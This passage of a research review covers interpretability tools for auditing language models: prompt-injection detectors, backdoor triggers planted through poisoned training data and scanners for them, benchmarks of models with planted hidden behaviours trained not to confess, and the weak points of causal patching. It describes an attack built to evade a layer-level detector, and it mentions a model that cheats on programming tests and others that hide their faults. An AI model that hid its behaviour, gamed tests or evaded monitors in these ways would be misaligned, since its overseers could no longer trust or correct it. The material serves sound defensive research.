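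| Method and what it reads | Qwen3.6 35B, successful | Qwen3.6 35B, failed | Gemma 4 26B, successful | Gemma 4 26B, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker: loss of attention to the user's task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Exposure probe: whether the agent has just read an injection | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Role probe: whether outside text resembles system instructions | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
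| J-lens: concepts the model could put into words | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| PIShield: difference between clean and injected prompts | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

PIShield has the best overall score on Gemma, but it is better at catching attacks that fail than attacks that succeed. Perhaps models tend to resist the attacks they recognize, so a detector that relies on recognition misses the ones that succeed. Gupta and Tembey measured the signals without changing them, so their results don't show that lost attention causes the attacks to succeed.

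### Triggers left by poisoned training data

Someone who can slip text into a model's training data can teach it to behave normally until a particular phrase appears. Ordinary testing is unlikely to include that phrase. Researchers have studied how such triggers work in Gaperon, a family of French-English models whose developers deliberately included harmless ones. Three Latin words make the models continue an English text in French, and three others make them continue in German.

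*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared real triggers with made-up Latin phrases of the same length in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The study used activation patching to rank the attention heads that carry the trigger's effect and, separately, those that carry the language of an ordinary text. Depending on the model and language, three to six of the top ten heads were the same in both rankings, when chance would produce almost no overlap. Many detectors look for unusual activity, which a trigger that works through ordinary language heads may not produce. Switching off those heads to block the trigger could also damage the model's normal use of language.

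In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower component to switch off. They trained sparse autoencoders on the 1B and 8B models and searched for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests. The best feature in one autoencoder for the 8B model had an F1 score of 0.999, which means about two errors (missed cases plus false alarms) for every thousand correct detections.

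One feature in the attention output detected the French trigger perfectly, but ablating the features selected at that site had no effect on the language switch. Ablating selected features in the model's running total at layer 15 cut the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and a similar ablation cut the share of German continuations from 92% to zero. Only the features in the running total lie on the pathway, and the detection scores alone wouldn't have revealed this.

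All of this requires knowing the trigger, and a real auditor usually doesn't know it. When the researchers left triggers out of the autoencoder's training text, the results were worse. At layer 15, passing the activations through the autoencoder already disrupted the language switch, so they couldn't judge the ablation. At layer 26, ablation reduced French only from 75% to 39%. Even in this test, they needed triggered prompts to choose the features. Their autoencoders for the 24B model didn't train reliably.

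A scanner that Microsoft announced in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) can detect a backdoored model without knowing the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, collects strings that recur, and ranks them partly by their effect on attention. It then places the ten highest-ranked strings before ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change sharply. The scanner reads the model's internals but intervenes only on the input. It detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed output, and five of six backdoored to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

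The scanner depends on the model having memorized its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger is obsessive talk about a fictional franchise rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the trigger. The sampling was simpler than Microsoft's, so this isn't a full test of the scanner, but Bullwinkel and colleagues also say they focused on fixed triggers.

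*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling single heads in the critical layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reduced a trigger's success by 38% to 60%, depending on the head. Several heads evidently contribute to the effect and none produces all of it, so finding one important head doesn't mean that the others are harmless.

### Known attacks and new ones

If a component is tested with 300 attacks and none succeeds, the success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 1%. But this estimate assumes that attacks are drawn at random from the tester's collection, and attackers look for ones the collection left out.

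Yu and colleagues found that an edit that blocks attacks in one setting can fail in another. Editing along a direction that separates instructions from data in synthetic tool outputs cut the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 85% to 15%, but had almost no effect on attacks in Slack messages or in the agent's stored memory. Against attackers who adapted to the defence, editing along a fixed direction in Llama 3.1 8B didn't help (26% of attacks succeeded without the edit and 27% with it). Even with known attacks, 84% still succeeded after an edit at layer 24 of Qwen 2.5 7B in runs of three or more steps, compared with 25% in runs of one step.

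A component that passes tests against known attacks may therefore still fail on an untested input, or a new attack may bypass it. Defences that cover more of the model seem to work better. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) found that protecting only the last position at the last layer was ineffective, while protecting a range of final positions at earlier layers made the model substantially more robust.

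### Who benefits from the map

Barez and colleagues list malicious exploitation among the risks of interpretability research, and Wen and colleagues measured one case of it. They designed an attack to evade their layer 24 detector. With the false alarm rate held at 5%, the detector caught 48% of attacks, down from 100%, and the attacks still worked on the model. The separate text classifier's detection rate barely changed, falling from 62.5% to 60%. Combining detectors that rely on different signals therefore offers some protection when an attacker knows where one of them is.

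How much a map of a model's weak components helps an attacker depends on what else the attacker can do. An attacker who controls the weights can retrain the model, and so needs the map less. The map is more useful to someone who can only send inputs to another company's copy of a public model, because they can study the same weights separately and design inputs that target the weak component. Outsiders can't trace a weakness in a closed model to its components, which favours the defender unless a public model has the same weakness.

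Researchers mostly argue that publishing helps defenders more than attackers. Lasnier and colleagues point out that they used harmless triggers and introduced no new attack, and that defenders need to know about the blind spot in anomaly detection. Antoun and colleagues released their autoencoders under a licence that forbids using them to build harmful hidden behaviours, though a licence is unlikely to stop a determined attacker. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that knowing where interpretations are fragile could help someone make a model's internals misleading, but considers disclosure clearly beneficial because the same knowledge lets others certify when they can trust an interpretation.

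These arguments are stronger for methods than for the details of a particular defence. To check the result, other researchers need to know how Wen and colleagues found layer 24, but not which layer a company monitors in a model that customers are using. The fall from 100% to 48% is a good reason for the company not to disclose it.

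## Tests on models with planted faults

When a tester traces a hiring gap to one direction in a model, there is no answer key to check the result against. Nobody designed the bias, so nobody knows which components really carry it. Researchers can score a tracing method only where they put the answer there themselves, so they train models to have a planted fault, such as a bias or a hidden behaviour. They often call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies of biology. (Vohra and Ravikiran's artificial disparities applied the same idea to an audit's statistics, without changing a model.)

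Researchers who train a fault into a model still don't know which pathway produces it. If they train a model to recommend lower doses for Asian patients, for example, they know which detail of the input matters and how it affects the recommendation, but the training process determines which attention heads or neurons carry the effect. To know the pathway as well, they have to build a model around a chosen circuit, which they have mostly done for simple tasks.

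### Discovering a hidden behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only with a particular topic or user. For example, some models subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

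The researchers planted each behaviour either by training the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or by training it on 40,000 invented documents about tests that had supposedly revealed the behaviour. Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to confess. One method trained them to imitate answers with the confessions edited out. The other, called KTO, also penalized the original confessing answers. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confession produced 56 models.

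The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target model in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had an extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if another model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. The auditor did 16 runs on each target model in each configuration.

| What the agent had besides chat | Successful runs |
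|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. Text completion has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, and prefilling makes it begin an answer with words the agent chose. They helped only when a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at once.

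The winning score also depends partly on how the researchers planted the faults. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour is likely to write more such documents when it continues raw text. Text completion with generated prompts succeeded 86.6% of the time on models trained with documents and edited answers. On models trained with demonstrations and KTO, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

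The effect of the white-box tools also depended on how the models were trained. On the models trained with documents and edited answers, the tools averaged 46.9% success, compared with 40.2% for chat. On the models trained with demonstrations and edited answers, both averaged about 34%. On the KTO models, the white-box tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

None of the five white-box tools measured how much of an effect passed through a component of the model, so these results are not evidence against causal tests of a model's internals. Three of the tools only read activations: the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The other two intervened by steering the model and showed the agent the altered answer beside the ordinary one, but the steering was meant to draw out a confession.

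Activation patching would have been hard to use here because it needs two inputs that differ in a suspected cause, and the agent had to work out what to suspect. An auditor who already suspects that a model flatters Anthropic researchers can change the user's employer in the prompt, see whether the feedback changes, and patch between the two runs to find which parts of the model cause the difference. AuditBench doesn't test how well that would work.

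### Why good evidence didn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also judged the tools' outputs separately from the agent and found that some tools produced useful evidence without improving the agent's results. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

The agent often neglected its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without generated prompts, the agent never used the tool. Misleading output could also distract it. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. The agent also sometimes saw relevant evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent responded with general questions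 about puzzles and code.

A more capable agent might close some of this gap, and the agent's limits matter less when a person has already chosen what to test. But false confessions are a problem for any auditor, because what a steered model says about itself is an effect of the steering and may be unrelated to how it normally behaves.

The most encouraging white-box example was a model trained with documents and edited answers to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this planted behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with sparse autoencoder features. But the researchers had tuned their tools on a set of 12 models that included this one, and the agent succeeded in 15 runs with each of two of the black-box tools that used generated prompts.

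Planted faults need checking. In the first version of AuditBench, an error in the KTO data made some models add an invented user message after their own answer. The researchers found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. They also released versions of the models based on Qwen 3 14B, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. Only seven passed, so an auditor who found nothing in the other six might have been right.

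### Which facts affect a decision

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower task that is closer to the question of what drives a decision. The researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to answer yes or no according to a secret rule. Each input listed ten facts, for example about a car for sale, and the rule used between one and four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their rule correctly, a third learned to give a false explanation, and the rest had no training in explaining it.

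An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with a tool's output for the same ten cases, and predicted the model's decisions on the other 90. The table gives its accuracy, with a margin of error of about two points:

| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
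| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Ordinary gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the explanation was true, reading it worked best. Otherwise, the best tool was relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each fact contributes to the score. The other white-box tools added nothing reliable.

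Relevance patching revealed more than the gain of four or five points suggests. The researchers also scored how well the agent named the right facts, using F1, which penalizes both missed and wrong facts. For models without explanations, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%. But predicting decisions also requires knowing the thresholds. A rule that uses three facts has seven branching points (2³ − 1), and ten examples are rarely enough to locate them all.

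Zhong and colleagues then examined why the tools differed. Whether a fact belonged to the rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored, whether or not the model used it, a limitation the logit lens shares with probes.

### Scoring methods against a known circuit

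Neither of these benchmarks shows which components produce the planted behaviour. To build a model where this is known, researchers can write a small program, compile it into the weights of a transformer (the type of network behind language models), and train a second transformer to use the same circuit with more natural-looking weights. InterpBench is a collection of such models.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, trained one model in this spirit on the "Mary and John" task. They scored each method by AUROC, here the chance that it ranks a true connection above a false one. They also tested four ordinary models, whose true circuits nobody knows. For these, they kept between 0.1% and 100% of the connections and measured how far the circuit's performance was from the full model's:

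Distance = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a fraction k of the connections. A perfect method would have a distance of 0, and one whose circuits reproduced 60% of the behaviour at every size would have a distance of 0.4.

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC | GPT-2 Small, distance | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
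| Attribution patching, gradients averaged between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, values from a matched input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Learning which connections to keep | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Across all the tasks, attribution patching with gradients averaged between inputs did best, with several other methods close behind. Exact patching did very well on GPT-2 but, surprisingly, worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, because it is slow. They add that it tests each connection alone, so it can miss the effects of changing several together. But attribution patching also scores each connection alone, so interactions can't be the full explanation.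 The known-circuit column also covers only one model. A random ranking should score about 0.5 and got 0.44, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

The choice of replacement value also affects the results. On the ordinary models, attribution patching usually did better with values from a matched input than with averages, but the benchmark also used matched inputs to judge the circuits. On the known circuit, averages did slightly better. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this research, warns that the choice of replacement can reverse the ranking of methods.

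A competition later in 2025 produced better scores on the same benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that the best entries combined several methods or discarded connections whose effects changed sign between samples. On the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2, a combination of four methods scored 2.43 for circuit performance, compared with 1.85 for the benchmark's best method overall and 2.30 for exact patching. (Scores can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that oppose the right answer.) But the best entries usually improved the score for distance from the full model by only about 0.01, if at all. The published results don't include scores for the new methods on the known circuit.

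In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) extended InterpBench and tested circuit-finding methods on 16 known circuits. Attribution patching with averaged gradients had the highest median AUROC, followed by two methods that the researchers built from graph neural networks and tools for explaining them (0.950 and 0.946). When the researchers calculated AUROC over more cut-off points, ACDC, which relies on exact interventions, came first. Exact interventions can therefore locate circuits well, and the 0.28 may be specific to one model or set-up.

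A method can score this high and still make many mistakes. The median circuit contained 5.7% of a model's connections, so false connections outnumbered true ones by about 16 to 1, and a few highly ranked false ones could displace true ones from the selection. When the method with an AUROC of 0.946 could select no more connections than the true circuit had, its median precision was 53% and its median recall 46%, meaning that about half of the connections it selected were wrong and it missed more than half of the circuit. These figures matter more than the AUROC to an auditor who wants to disable a biased pathway.

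### Locating a variable

MIB's second set of tests asks where a model stores a particular variable, such as the continent that a city belongs to. Each method selects part of an activation. The test swaps that part between two inputs and checks whether the answer changes as it should. These results for Gemma 2 2B are averages over layers:

| Part of the activation swapped | City's continent | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question |
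|---|---|---|
| Subspace from distributed alignment search | 75% | 77% |
| Selected neurons | 66% | 63% |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 64% | 51% |
| Whole activation | 48% | 44% |

Distributed alignment search usually ranked first, as expected, because it trains its subspace to make such swaps succeed. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons, even though they are designed to separate concepts. The only team to enter this part of the 2025 competition improved on the earlier results with methods that allow curved representations, which a single direction can't capture.

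The variables in these tests are guesses about how the models work. For two-digit addition, the researchers looked for a "carry the one" variable. The best method averaged only 54% in Llama 3.1 8B, and the results for Gemma were at chance. Either the methods failed or the models don't add that way, and without a planted answer there is no way to tell which from the score.

### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

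The main reason for doubt is that researchers usually plant a fault by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. This can leave a strong trace in the activations, whereas a bias acquired gradually from varied data might not. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether the planting method matters. They gave small models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

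Quirks still varied widely in how easily tools could detect them, and no planting method consistently produced the easiest ones to detect. The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into the model's original training on preferred and rejected answers, often produced the hardest ones to detect. The researchers also taught the quirks to new models by training them to imitate the first set's answers. An activation oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the first set but only 16.3% of the time in the imitators. Most of the successes relied on comparing the model with its original version, which an auditor of a commercial model may not have.

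Planted faults can also be unrealistically hard to find. AuditBench's models were trained to conceal their faults, whereas a hiring model that favours some names probably wasn't. Planting a fault can damage the model too. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the models from *Pando* with a gentler method, which brought their general abilities closer to the original Gemma's. The logit lens's results improved most on the models that recovered the most ability. Some of the tools' earlier failures may therefore have come from the damage, which weakens Zhong and colleagues' argument that tools that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to work in real audits.

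Wang and colleagues also planted three biases that a medical model might acquire. One set of models diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, one recommended more aggressive treatment for young patients, and one recommended lower doses for Asian patients. The models were trained to give the original answer in cases without the relevant attribute, so the researchers could check that the attribute triggered the bias.

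An auditing agent then investigated 163 of these models. It identified the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily. Without white-box tools, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. All three white-box tools helped with race, but steering towards honesty made the results for age slightly worse. As in AuditBench, the agent had to discover the bias. Testers could also use the matched cases for activation patching, to see how well they can trace a bias whose cause is already known.

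Planted faults are useful partly because some real faults arise in a similar way. Companies also fine-tune finished models on selected examples, and alignment training changed how strongly race and gender affected hiring choices in the models that Wang, Shen and Thaler tested. Planted faults are also the only ones whose strength researchers can set in advance. Szablewski and colleagues recommend that researchers keep using them, but plant each fault in several ways and match its strength before comparing tools. Success on all these versions is better evidence that a tool will work on a fault nobody planted.

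*Would this change your answer?* (2026) instead uses behaviour that models already have. It measures how much a tool's output helps an agent predict a model's behaviour, and it checks explanations by experiment. To check the explanation that an applicant's college decided the outcome, for example, a tester can change the college and run the model again. This supplies a correct answer without planting a fault, but only about the effect of the input. Researchers still depend on circuits they built themselves for a correct answer about the route inside the model.

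## Where causal tests mislead

Planted faults can show a tracing method's error rate, but often not why the errors occur. Researchers now understand several of the causes. Some lead testers to blame a component that the model doesn't normally use (a false alarm), and others lead them to overlook a component that matters (a missed fault).

### Activations the model never produces

A patch can put a model into a state that no ordinary input would produce. Suppose a tester records two numbers from one layer for thousands of résumés, and every pair falls within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). One résumé gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). If the tester replaces the first résumé's second number with the second résumé's, the result is (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant,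 Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping coordinates will eventually produce such points unless the ordinary activations fill a box lined up with the axes. The paper also reports clear shifts away from ordinary activations in three common methods: patching along an average difference, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search.

These shifts are often harmless. If the next weight matrix W maps a shift v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, and the shift does not affect the later layers. But a shift can mislead the tester when it activates a part of the model that ordinary inputs leave inactive. The decision may then change as the tester predicted, but through a pathway that the model does not use normally.

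Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such routes into four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. In the simplest version, each added unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP, u is a fixed direction, and b lies just above the highest value that u·x reaches on any of the test prompts. The unit therefore outputs zero on all of those prompts and leaves the model's answers alone, but a patch that pushes u·x past b switches it on. By turning the added routes off and repeating each patch, the researchers could see which successes depended on them.

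The distance between a patched activation and ordinary ones is a poor guide to whether the patch worked through a genuine pathway or an added route. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models, uses this distance to flag patches and treats a flagged patch as harmful if it has a sizeable effect, but a genuine pathway also produces a sizeable effect. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two distance measures did worse than guessing at identifying successes that depended on an added route (AUROC 0.21 to 0.46). Those patches tended to lie closer to ordinary activations than the genuine successes did, perhaps because an added route lets a small change alter the decision. The distance measure in *reward-lens* scored from 0.28 to 0.82 across Liu and Chen's models and tasks.

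Their own check limits every later MLP neuron to the range it takes in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much the decision margin shrinks. Suppose ordinary decisions have a typical margin of 4 on the decision score, and a patched run has a margin of 3 that falls to 0.5 under these limits. The hidden routes then contributed (3 − 0.5) / 4, or 63% of a typical margin. This check worked well (AUROC 0.82 to 1.00) when the added routes drove individual neurons out of their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity helped in most of those cases, but no check was reliable in all of them.

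In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. This is only partly reassuring about ordinary patching. On the planted routes, the same check caught 80% to 94% of the cases with out-of-range neurons but at most 2.6% of the cases with unusual combinations. Nobody knows how common cases with unusual combinations are in real models.

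### Components that compensate for each other

Ablation has the opposite weakness, because other components can take over the function of the one removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to produce such compensation.

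*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much other components compensate when each attention head in Pythia-1B is ablated, using a million tokens of text. It compared how much a head directly adds to the score of the next word with how much that score falls when the head is ablated. If a head directly adds 1.0 but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.3, other components have made up the remaining 0.7. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete, so ablating a head still caused a small but noticeable loss.

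A tester looking for the source of a hiring gap could easily dismiss that head. This would be a mistake if the tester wants to know what the head does in ordinary decisions, because 0.3 is less than a third of the true figure. But 0.3 is the correct prediction of what will happen if the employer disables the head.

The main remedy is to calculate the head's direct contribution before removing anything, or to hold later components at their original values, as path patching does. The tester can also ablate the suspected backups along with the head. Liu and Chen warn that limiting neurons to their usual ranges can also trigger self-repair, which distorts their estimate of how much a decision depended on hidden routes.

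### Routes that exist only during the test

When a tester searches for the direction that best changes a decision, the search may find one that the model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

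Only the third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but does not affect the output, and the second could change the output but is always 0.

Suppose a tester runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), which has a component of (2, 2, 0) along this direction. The patch therefore changes the units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the run on 5 exactly, although neither of the units the patch changed contributes to the output in an ordinary run.

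The MLPs in language models have plenty of room for such directions. In GPT-2 Small, 3,072 hidden values in each MLP feed into 768 outputs, so the outputs ignore at least 2,304 dimensions. Makelov and colleagues looked at the "Mary and John" task and used distributed alignment search on an MLP that earlier research had found unimportant. They measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name:

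| What the patch copied from the MLP | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that the MLP's output uses | 13.5% |
| Only the part that it ignores | 0% |

Neither part has much effect alone, so most of the effect comes from combining them, as in the small network. The same search gave a much more believable result in the model's running total after that layer. There the whole activation reduced the preference by 124% and the learned direction by 141%, and other experiments confirmed that the model uses the direction. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend checking learned directions in MLPs especially carefully.

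Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them developed distributed alignment search, and they regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information. They argue that sound directions would also fail the test of splitting a direction into used and ignored parts. For example, the third unit in the small network carries the signal, but they calculate that patching only the used part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5.

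That figure depends on leaving the used part at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the whole line it spans, which means scaling it up to length 1. The output then reaches 5 and the third unit passes the test, but so does the misleading direction, because a network with a single output uses only one direction. The small network therefore shows how a dormant route can arise, but we can't use it to tell whether the test for dormant routes works.

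Liu and Chen's models offer better evidence, because the researchers knew where the added routes were. When they ran distributed alignment search on the "he" or "she" task, 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly through added routes that drove neurons out of range. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers barred the search from the directions that actually carried gender, it should have failed, but it succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, mostly through the added routes.

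In unmodified models, such restricted searches usually found no sign of dormant routes. None of 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on the verb task relied heavily on them, but nobody can confirm that these used the wrong mechanism because the correct one is unknown. Dormant routes are a risk when a tester optimizes a direction, but there is little evidence that they are common in unmodified models.

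One remedy is to change what the search optimizes. Grant and colleagues added a penalty for unusual activations at the point of the patch, which reduced the shifts in a 7-billion-parameter model without lowering accuracy. Their penalty discourages harmless shifts as well as harmful ones. Liu and Chen instead penalized unusual activations in later layers. In GPT-2, this cut the share of successes that came through out-of-range routes from at least 98.5% to under 5%, but it also lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. They haven't tested this penalty on larger models. It also failed when they barred the search from the genuine directions, since at least 92% of the remaining successes still used the added routes.

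### When a part does more than the whole

The MLP result is also odd because copying one direction had a large effect while copying the entire activation had almost none. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen. If a tester splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up to approximately the effect of copying the whole. If the whole moves the decision score by 1 and one part moves it by 3, the rest must move it back by about 2.

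A large effect from one part therefore shows that the search has left out something that opposes the change, not that the part isolates the concept more cleanly. The opposition may be real, as when two pathways cancel each other, but a search that scores parts higher for larger effects will favor those that leave more of it out.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this just before the output, where copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction learned from movie reviews moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole activation did. When they set the search to match the total effect instead of maximizing the effect, the learned directions came close to it across 14 models. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, the median score of distributed alignment search was two to three times that of copying the whole activation.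 The researchers attribute this lead to the same excess effect.

Their remedy, which takes little extra work, is to patch the whole activation at the same place and report the result beside the learned patch's result. It works best when the two inputs differ only in the attribute under test, such as two résumés that are identical except for the name. If the inputs also differ in other ways, patching the whole activation brings in unrelated information, so patching a well-chosen part can legitimately work better.

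### Scores, replacement values and prompts

The same MLP direction can look important or trivial depending on how its effect is measured. Intervening on it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but changed the model's prediction in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They point out that a fall in the probability of a name from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as a reduction of about 50% on the first measure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits often spread a signal over several components, and that three components of this strength would reliably change the prediction. Both points are fair, and a tester can address them by reporting the raw change in the score and the number of changed decisions alongside the percentage reduction.

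The result of a causal test can depend on the replacement value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Replacing A with 0 never changes the output, because B still copies X. Replacing A with 1 changes the output whenever X is 0. A tester who tried only 0 would wrongly conclude that A has no effect on the output.

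Results can also fail to carry over to other prompts. Nguyen and Tan's race subspaces, for example, did not carry over when the same admissions profiles appeared as a bulleted list. This is more likely when the examples are narrow. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues learned a direction from a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to make the model return the other fact's answer and would probably fail on any other pair. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

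Results can depend on the hardware. When Liu and Chen reran one of their GPT-2 experiments with the same code on a different graphics processor, several detection scores changed by up to 0.21. They therefore report averages over many set-ups.

### Finding a fault and repairing it

The place where a causal test locates a fault may not be the best place to repair it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined whether test results predict the success of edits to a model's factual knowledge. It used causal tracing, a kind of activation patching, to measure how strongly each layer helped restore a fact. It also edited the weights of different layers to change what the model said. After accounting for which layer was edited, the paper found that the tracing results explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in the edits' success.

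Makelov and colleagues partly explain this by showing that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the weights. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact, so a successful repair is weak evidence about where the fault was.

A simpler reason, which applies to models generally, is that a signal passes through many layers on its way to the output, and a change to any of them may block or override it. In MedGemma, for instance, training the early layers reduced contradictions more than training the layers identified by tracing. Testers can still use tracing to decide where to start, but they should try the repair in several places, including some that tracing didn't identify, and choose between them by how the model behaves on new cases.

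### Several explanations for one model

In the example with units A and B, three circuits reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both together. In each case the tester sets everything outside the circuit to 0, and the output still equals X. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help the tester choose between A and B, because they are interchangeable.

More varied interventions help. If the tester sets A to 1 while X is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B would output 0, so the tester can rule it out. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A. Only the circuit with both units matches the network in every case. In a large model, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits, and a backup route may operate only in some contexts.

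If a biased hiring model has two routes that can each carry the effect of an applicant's name, a tester might find one, confirm that it reproduces the gap in the model's decisions, and disable it, but still see the same gap. It would be accurate to report that either route alone is enough to produce the gap.

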